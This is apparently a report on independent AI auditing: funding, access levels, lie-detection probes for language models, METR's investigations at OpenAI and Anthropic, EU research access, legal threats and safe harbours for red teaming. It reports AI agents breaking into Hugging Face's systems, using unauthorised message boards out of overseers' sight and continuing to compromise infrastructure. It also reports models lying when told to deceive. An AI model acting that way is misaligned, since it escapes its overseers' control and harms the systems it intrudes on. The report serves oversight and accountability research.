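An outsider passes the four tests with respect to the audited company but still needs funding. The money usually comes from universities, governments, foundations and wealthy donors, any of which can withdraw it. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) describes money as the most consistent pressure on independent researchers.

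The Coalition reports that US government bodies have made targeted cuts to research funding. Foundations fear lawsuits and other threats from the Trump administration if they pay for work on subjects such as disinformation or discrimination. As these sources shrink, funders with close ties to Silicon Valley become more important. According to the Coalition, those funders are more interested in research on distant threats to humanity than on present harms or the dominance of AI companies.

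The account draws on a survey of the Coalition's members, who take no money from large technology companies and want more funding for their kind of work. The survey is good evidence of these researchers' experience, but it doesn't measure how much money has moved from one subject to another. Some evaluators do have plentiful funding. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It plans to spend some of that on investigating incidents that have already happened, so the line between distant threats and present harms is less clear than the Coalition suggests.

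Funders influence research mostly by choosing which subjects to pay for, so publishing data is only a partial safeguard. Readers can use the data to detect a slanted result, but not to discover which studies nobody funded. Outsiders can protect themselves by taking money from several kinds of funder and refusing any grant that lets the donor approve questions or read drafts. Small newsrooms and advocacy groups often can't afford to refuse, so a pooled fund with long grants and an independent selection panel would probably help them most.

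## Access: what outsiders are allowed to see

An outsider with secure funding still needs access to the system. Anyone with a chatbot account can ask it questions and read the answers, but this doesn't show how the model produced those answers, what its makers knew, or how many other people got the same reply.

### Levels of access

| Level | What the auditor sees | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
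| Black-box access | Inputs and outputs | Does a hiring tool reject more women than equally qualified men? |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model considered each possible answer | Did a change of name weaken the model's preference without changing its answer? |
| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes between input and output | Does the model process a lie differently from an honest reply? |
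| Documents, logs and training data | Records of how the company built, tested and used the system | How many people did the system harm, and did the company know? |

Suppose a model gives "hire" a 95 percent probability with one applicant's name and 60 percent with another. If it always reports the more likely answer, an auditor with black-box access sees "hire" both times and misses the difference. If it picks its answer at random with those probabilities, the auditor can estimate them by asking repeatedly. A hundred repeats would estimate the 60 percent to within about 10 points, so extra queries can sometimes replace deeper access.

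Activations come from the hidden layers of a neural network, the stages of calculation between input and output. They can reveal information that the final answer leaves out, but someone has to learn to interpret them.

Outsiders can learn things from a company's records that they cannot learn by testing its model. Testers could have shown that Meta's chatbots flirted with children, but only the leaked rules showed that Meta's staff had approved it. Training data can also expose a fault that is hard to find from outside. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data succeeded, while a team limited to ordinary queries failed.

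### How much access does an audit need?

Companies and auditors usually argue only about access to the model. Goyal and colleagues tested how much more queries or more computing power could make up for a lack of access. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor was allowed to see. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could use and how far into the audited model it could see, and ran every combination 64 times. An auditor could exchange one combination for another that gives equally good audits.

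| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Has the developer swapped in the model's answer to another query? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
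| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

For the fairness task, the researchers trained classifiers on invented data and rewarded some of them for treating two groups differently, so that the true gap between the groups' average predictions varied widely, on a scale from 0 (equal) to 1 (the largest possible gap). With all but the smallest probes, extra queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs alone, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

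The second task simulated a dishonest developer. For example, when asked for the model's decision on one person, the developer might return the opposite decision, which the model had made about a similar person. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

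A probe given only the model's yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Full access brought the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes with very little data or computing power.

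In the third task, the four language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The table shows the probes' average scores on the same scale. The top-left figure follows from the reported gain of about 0.17 from extra transcripts.

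| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing hidden layer. After the first hidden layer, each further one added 0.01 or less to the score on average. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could fully replace the hidden layers. If a rule set the required level of access by testing Gemma, an auditor of Mistral would get too little.

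More queries can therefore replace access only when the outputs contain the relevant information, even if in a weak or noisy form. A company that refuses to reveal activations could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries, but the same offer would be useless to an auditor who suspected the company of swapping answers. That auditor might do better to collect decisions from real users and compare them with what the company reported.

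Even the best lie detectors worked badly on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from and 0.67 on other kinds. In one new setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at recognising new lies, probably because they had adapted too closely to the old ones. An auditor with deep access could therefore end up with a detector that scores almost perfectly on familiar lies but misses important lies of other kinds.

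The simulations probably describe the general pattern better than the exact amounts. The classifiers in the first two tasks used only five inputs and invented data, whereas a real hiring tool may use hundreds. To train the probes, Goyal and colleagues also needed models with known fairness gaps, which a real auditor would seldom have. Other methods might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum. The experiments also leave out training data, documents and logs, which auditors need to investigate an incident.

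### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let three people investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They were contracted auditors, but OpenAI did not pay them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes the terms of the investigation along with the findings.

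The agreement of 29 July limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

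The first six questions resembled ones METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation and repairs were also out of scope.

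OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. By the company's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not look into the earlier message board use or the later compromises.

They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, for two days each time. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

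An auditor who relies on records chosen by the company needs a way to detect what is missing. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not withheld a large part of the record for those dates. The return visits made this check possible, since the first two visits had provided only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

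The investigators had detailed logs but could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore lacked even black-box access and could not change an instruction to see whether the model would behave differently.

OpenAI let the investigators use its models for free to analyse the records, which would have cost about $400,000 at its usual prices. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely for much of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. With more people or more time they could have relied on it less, though nobody could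 have read everything.

### What the redactions cost

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to the company included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The company also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to the investigators, it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

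A less visible drawback was the investigators' own caution. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting anyone after the next serious incident. This affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their answers to the seven questions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different if OpenAI had been obliged to give the investigators access.

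Critics complained that the team was much too small, that the list of questions left out the most important ones, and that it was reckless to analyse the agents with one of the models involved. Some said nobody should call a report independent if the company could redact it and decide whether to invite its writers back. They wanted an inquiry more like an air-crash investigation, with access that didn't depend on the company's goodwill. Goyal and colleagues cite the same restrictions as evidence that it is still unresolved what authority auditors should have, even after serious incidents.

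The investigators praised OpenAI for involving them while its own inquiry was still under way and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Their praise is reasonable. The public learned a great deal that OpenAI's own report could not have established as credibly, but only about the events and questions that OpenAI had agreed to let them examine.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent roughly 140 working days at Anthropic, compared with 18 at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

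METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

Access to private documents changed what METR could say about Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which METR was able to read. The central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures from the private version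 to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The factor mattered because of a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold.

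Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might have preferred a different one, but they can't check METR's choice.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written a month after the OpenAI investigation, Cotra (2026) explains why transparency matters more for AI than for a mature industry. An accountant can verify a company's profit by following settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and AI companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could check. Cotra, giving a personal view, argues that safety standards can't develop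 if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

The table compares the terms of four METR projects.

| Project | What METR could see | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Methods and results of one set of safety experiments | Approval before publication |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Transcripts, message-board data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information |
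| Anthropic, October 2026 | One internal risk report | Veto and redaction |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews | Redaction of non-public information |

In the earliest project, METR (2025) worked under a non-disclosure agreement to review how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous by training it further. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

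METR gained better rights in the November assessment but lost most of its best evidence. The two reviews of Anthropic differ in how much there was to hide, because Jurkovic and colleagues had read only one document. As auditors see more secrets, the right to publish matters more, and readers can infer less from a formal promise of independence about how much evidence they will see.

### The legal route in the European Union

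Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers access that doesn't depend on an invitation. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The procedure has five steps:

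1. The researcher applies to the national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the company has its EU base. For most of the big American platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The researcher can also apply through the coordinator at home, which makes a first assessment, but the coordinator in the company's country decides.
2. The coordinator checks the applicant. A "vetted researcher" must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, be able to protect the data, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
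3. The coordinator checks the project. It must study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children or fundamental rights, or what the company does to reduce them. The data must also be necessary for the research.
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
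5. The company provides the data in the way the request specifies, for example through an interface or in a secure computing environment.

Researchers can ask for records of what users saw and how they reacted, the data behind recommendations and targeted advertising, information on content moderation, and the results of tests on new features. Such data would have shown, for example, how many people had seen each of Grok's images, which the groups counting the images could not determine.

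The procedure is slow by a journalist's standards. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide on an application, so someone who applied on the first day might have waited until late February 2026 before the company received a request. AI Forensics, by contrast, published its first count of Grok's images within a week of the surge.

Journalists can't normally become vetted researchers, because a newspaper is not a research organisation. They can work with a university that applies, but the university is then responsible for how everyone uses the data. A campaign group can qualify if it is a non-profit whose main purpose includes scientific research, so an organisation like AI Forensics is more likely to qualify than one that mostly lobbies or sues.

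A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and how often they were shared. It is more useful to campaigners because researchers at non-profit organisations can use this data without belonging to a research organisation or waiting for a coordinator's approval. They must still be independent of commercial interests, which probably excludes most newspapers but may still allow a non-profit newsroom.

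On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms forbade eligible researchers from collecting that data themselves, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches were its misleading blue check marks and its incomplete archive of advertisements. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. In October 2025 the Commission had also reached a preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

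Article 40 applies to AI mainly when it is part of a large platform or search engine. Researchers can study the software that ranks videos on TikTok or selects advertisements on Facebook, and they could ask about the images Grok posted on X. It doesn't cover an employer's hiring software, a city's welfare model or police face recognition, however many people they affect. A separate chatbot falls under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right.

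### Trade secrets, privacy and mediated access

Companies have real secrets to protect. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that people can use even ordinary queries to infer a model's design, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper copy. An evaluator who sees internal plans could help a competitor far more. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take what they learned to competitors. The companies discussed having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

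Each precaution has a drawback. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague is watching, and a ban on working at two companies would be hard on a field with so few specialists. More seriously, the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The speed of Anthropic's research is an example, because competitors would like to know how the company achieved it and the public has reason to worry about it. Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and METR needed such information to make its estimate.

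Privacy is a stronger reason for restricting access in some cases, because the people in the data have no say in the dispute. Lighthouse Reports could test Rotterdam's model more thoroughly after the city accidentally released its training data, but that data described welfare recipients who had never agreed to share it. Removing names doesn't always protect people, since a few details about age, family and neighbourhood can identify someone.

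Mediated access can protect both kinds of secret. In NIST's tests of face recognition, developers submit compiled programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers with government photographs. NIST doesn't need the source code, and the developers never see the photographs, so NIST could make its 2019 comparison without releasing anybody's visa or police photograph. NIST publishes error rates under the developers' names, so a company can't suppress a bad result after seeing it.

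The design works well because the question is narrow. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, so it can mark each answer right or wrong. It doesn't examine how the programs work, so it can't explain why one performs worse on a particular group, and it tests only what developers choose to submit. A similar body could run fairness tests on hiring software, using real job applications that no outsider should be allowed to copy. Such a body would be less useful after an incident like the one at OpenAI, when investigators don't know in advance which records matter.

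Amsterdam offered a simpler version by running the reporters' tests itself, but this meant the city was mediating an examination of itself. Having a separate body mediate would remove that weakness.

An independent body could also decide what to redact. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on a reviewer for Facebook's housing advertisements, and the court could settle disputes over the information the reviewer needed. METR had no such body to turn to at Anthropic. An independent body could ask the company to show how a particular figure would help a competitor, and could order the figure's release once the models it described were out of date.

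## Legal threats to outsiders and proposals to protect them

Outsiders can often test a company's product without its permission, but the company may sue them, close their accounts or demand their files. Governments and donors can also pressure them. The table lists the main risks and the usual responses, mostly under US law.

| Risk | Who can impose it | What an outsider can answer |
|---|---|---|
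| Computer-misuse law | Prosecutors, and companies that claim losses | The site was open to any user, so nobody broke in |
| Breach of terms of service | The company, through a civil court | The company lost nothing, or the term is unenforceable |
| Account ban | The company, without a court | An appeal to the company, or publicity |
| Defamation suit | The company or person criticised | The statement is true or is an opinion |
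| Subpoena | A party to a lawsuit, a legislature or an agency | The demand is too broad, and a court should narrow or cancel it |
| Loss of funding | Donors, governments and universities | Usually nothing, except to find other funders |
| Immigration measures | The government | A lawsuit, though foreigners abroad have few rights of their own |

Hacking claims, contract claims and account bans arise from how researchers gather evidence, so researchers can reduce these risks by choosing their methods carefully. The remaining risks depend more on what people publish or campaign for, so careful methods help less.

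### When breaking a website's rules is a crime

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Prosecutors and companies sometimes argued that breaking a website's terms of service violated the Act. Many sites forbid false names and automated collection, so on that reading a researcher who ran a sock puppet audit could go to prison.

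Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, sued the government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016 with three other academics and a news publisher. The two academics still pursuing the case in 2020 wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test hiring algorithms for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act, because otherwise each company could decide what is criminal by changing its terms. This meant the researchers' plan didn't violate the Act, so the judge dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

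The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) does bind them. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court ruled six to three that this did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to use the database and using it for a bad reason was not hacking. The majority compared the test to a gate, which is either open to a person or closed.

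The Court expressly left open whether a company can bar access under the Act only with a technical barrier, such as a password, or also with a contract or policy. A researcher who reads public pages without logging in therefore runs little risk, and one who opens an ordinary account under a false name probably runs only slightly more. The risk is greater once a company has revoked permission by letter and blocked the account. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a business had broken the Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after such a letter, and *Van Buren* did not overrule that decision. Neither *Sandvig* nor *Van Buren* addresses chatbots. It is unclear whether a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, bypasses a barrier to access or only uses permitted access in a way the company dislikes.

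Both cases concern the federal hacking law, so they don't stop a company from suing for breach of contract. hiQ Labs, a business that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that this probably wasn't hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. A university team that collects data without selling it would cause less commercial harm, but it would still have to pay lawyers to make that argument.

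### Facebook and two browser extensions

In October 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University, whose browser extension copied the political advertisements shown to volunteers who installed it, along with Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. Facebook said its terms forbade automated collection and told the researchers to stop collecting the data and delete what they had. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook closed their accounts, which also cut them off from data they had been using to study vaccine misinformation.

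Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. A commission official replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The reply didn't reopen the accounts, since a company can close an account without a court's approval. Other researchers formed the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022 after Facebook's demand, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

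The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch was less willing to fight. About 1,500 volunteers used its extension to record what Instagram, which Facebook also owns, showed them. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke Instagram's terms and European privacy law, and mentioned a "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project in July and deleted its data. Facebook denied threatening a lawsuit. No court ever considered the privacy objection, so the group may have given up a lawful study because it couldn't afford a court case.

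In 2023 X sued CCDH, which later counted Grok's images, over reports that the platform tolerated hate speech, and claimed that advertisers had left as a result. X relied mainly on breach of contract and hacking law and did not allege defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech, and X appealed. California has a law for ending such suits early, but many other places have no such law.

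### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. In a US federal lawsuit, one side's lawyers can send subpoenas to people outside the case without first asking a judge. OpenAI did this in 2025 while defending itself against Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised the plan. They ranged from the San Francisco Foundation to the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee.

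OpenAI asked the Midas Project to name every donor, with dates and amounts, and to hand over all its documents about OpenAI's governance. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI also wanted the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project had recently helped publish a critical report based partly on confidential conversations, so full compliance would have given OpenAI the names of people who had spoken against it. OpenAI also demanded that Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, hand over communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had helped draft.

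Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor, and called subpoenas a standard way to gather information (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

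OpenAI could reasonably ask about funding from Musk. He had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which it also subpoenaed, although Encode and the Midas Project both said they had never taken money from him. But OpenAI didn't need a list of every journalist a group had spoken to in order to learn about Musk's donations, and Encode's messages about SB 53 had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. The breadth of the demands made the subpoenas expensive to answer, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, since lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get.

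Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of its income. Every insurer that Johnston then approached for legal cover refused, at least one because of the dispute.

A judge had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge blocked further requests about the offer on 29 August, for the time being. The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena on 2 October.

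Encode told OpenAI that it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it, and had received no reply by 10 October. Johnston also avoided producing everything on the list. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month. The lawsuit went to trial, and in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not address the non-profits' complaint of intimidation.

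Legislatures can also issue subpoenas. A committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. The observatory also faced private lawsuits. It lost its funding and its leaders, and wound down in 2024.

### Visa bans on researchers and campaigners

In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreigners who were "complicit in" censoring Americans. The internal memorandum behind the policy mostly cited actions by foreign governments, such as fining American platforms. In December the State Department extended the policy to ordinary workers. It told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign staff, had worked on misinformation, fact-checking or content moderation. If they had,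 officers were to look for grounds to refuse the visa.

On 23 December, less than three weeks after the European Commission fined X, Rubio barred five people from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about breaking EU law
- Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH
- Clare Melford, whose organisation rated news sites for the risk of disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse

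Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident and faced deportation. Two days later, a judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026 because both CCDH and Melford's organisation were members. According to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026), the government argued that the Coalition itself had suffered no injury. Chief Judge James Boasberg disagreed because the Coalition had stopped holding events in the United States, was paying for an extra summit to protect its foreign members, and had lost report contributors who were afraid to be named.

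On 14 July Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. He concluded that it probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it penalised people for favouring one side of a debate about moderation. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech, and called Breton "at most a closer case" because Breton had written to Musk while in office. But he found that the government had not shown that the campaigners held or helped to exercise any such power.

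The suspension applies to everyone, not only to the Coalition's members, but it is temporary and incomplete. Boasberg did not rule on any individual's ban or deportation, and the government can still enforce immigration law on other grounds. The law even lets the Secretary of State exclude a person for lawful speech if the Secretary personally finds that admission would compromise a compelling foreign-policy interest and notifies Congress. Boasberg also declined to forbid retaliation against people who had taken part in the lawsuit, because he saw no concrete threat while the policy was suspended. A researcher on a temporary visa may reasonably decide not to rely on this protection. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the Coalition, calls the decision an initial victory.

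### Pressure on researchers and on company staff

Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research reported other problems besides money in its October 2026 survey. Among independent AI researchers, 72 percent said developers' lack of transparency was a major barrier to their work. Among all researchers surveyed, 55 percent said their personal safety was getting worse.

The Coalition's announcement gives no sample size. If 100 people answered the question about safety, chance alone could move the result by about 10 percentage points either way. Self-selection is a bigger problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. The Coalition exists to defend researchers under pressure, so people who have received threats are more likely to join it and perhaps more likely to answer. The figures describe a group of roughly 500 individuals and organisations, not technology researchers in general.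 In the previous survey, summarised in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, nearly 70 percent reported threats to their safety or security. The newer question was about whether conditions were worsening, so the two results can't show a trend.

Company employees who talk to evaluators may be at risk too. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said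 that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the company's rules. The three were insiders, so protections for outsiders would not have covered them. But METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents that summer had relied on interviews with nine of its researchers. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less.

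### A safe harbour for AI testing

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith under stated conditions. People who look for security holes in ordinary software already have several protections. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* lists companies' voluntary safe harbours, accepted rules for disclosing faults, and safeguards from the Justice Department, which has a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous advice may not count as a security researcher, and so may not have any of these protections.

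*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their systems in good faith, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

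Under the legal promise, a company agrees not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researcher follows established practice for disclosing security faults. That usually means avoiding harm to other users, leaving their private data alone, reporting the fault to the company and giving it reasonable time to fix it before publishing. The waiting period suits security holes, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about them, but it suits journalism less well. If outsiders had given xAI three months to repair Grok before publishing their counts, the public would have learned the scale of the abuse long after the worst of it.

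To find out whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, a tester has to ask for them, and that request looks the same as a criminal's to the company's automated filters. Under the proposal's technical promise, companies would not suspend people's accounts for such research. They could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers beforehand, and would give anyone they suspended a fair appeal. Independent vetting matters because a company that vets researchers itself can favour friendly ones.

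Companies have only partly adopted the proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security researchers to some academic work on model safety, though its exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic has paid invited testers to look for jailbreaks, which protects those testers but not anyone who does the same uninvited. When Stanford HAI reviewed the situation after the open letter, companies' policies still did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess national security threats.

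A voluntary promise also has limits that better drafting can't remove. The company can withdraw it for future work, and normally decides who acted in good faith. The promise binds only that company, so OpenAI's terms are no defence if X sues. It doesn't bind prosecutors either. It still helps indirectly against a prosecution, because hacking law depends on whether access was authorised, and the company would have authorised it.

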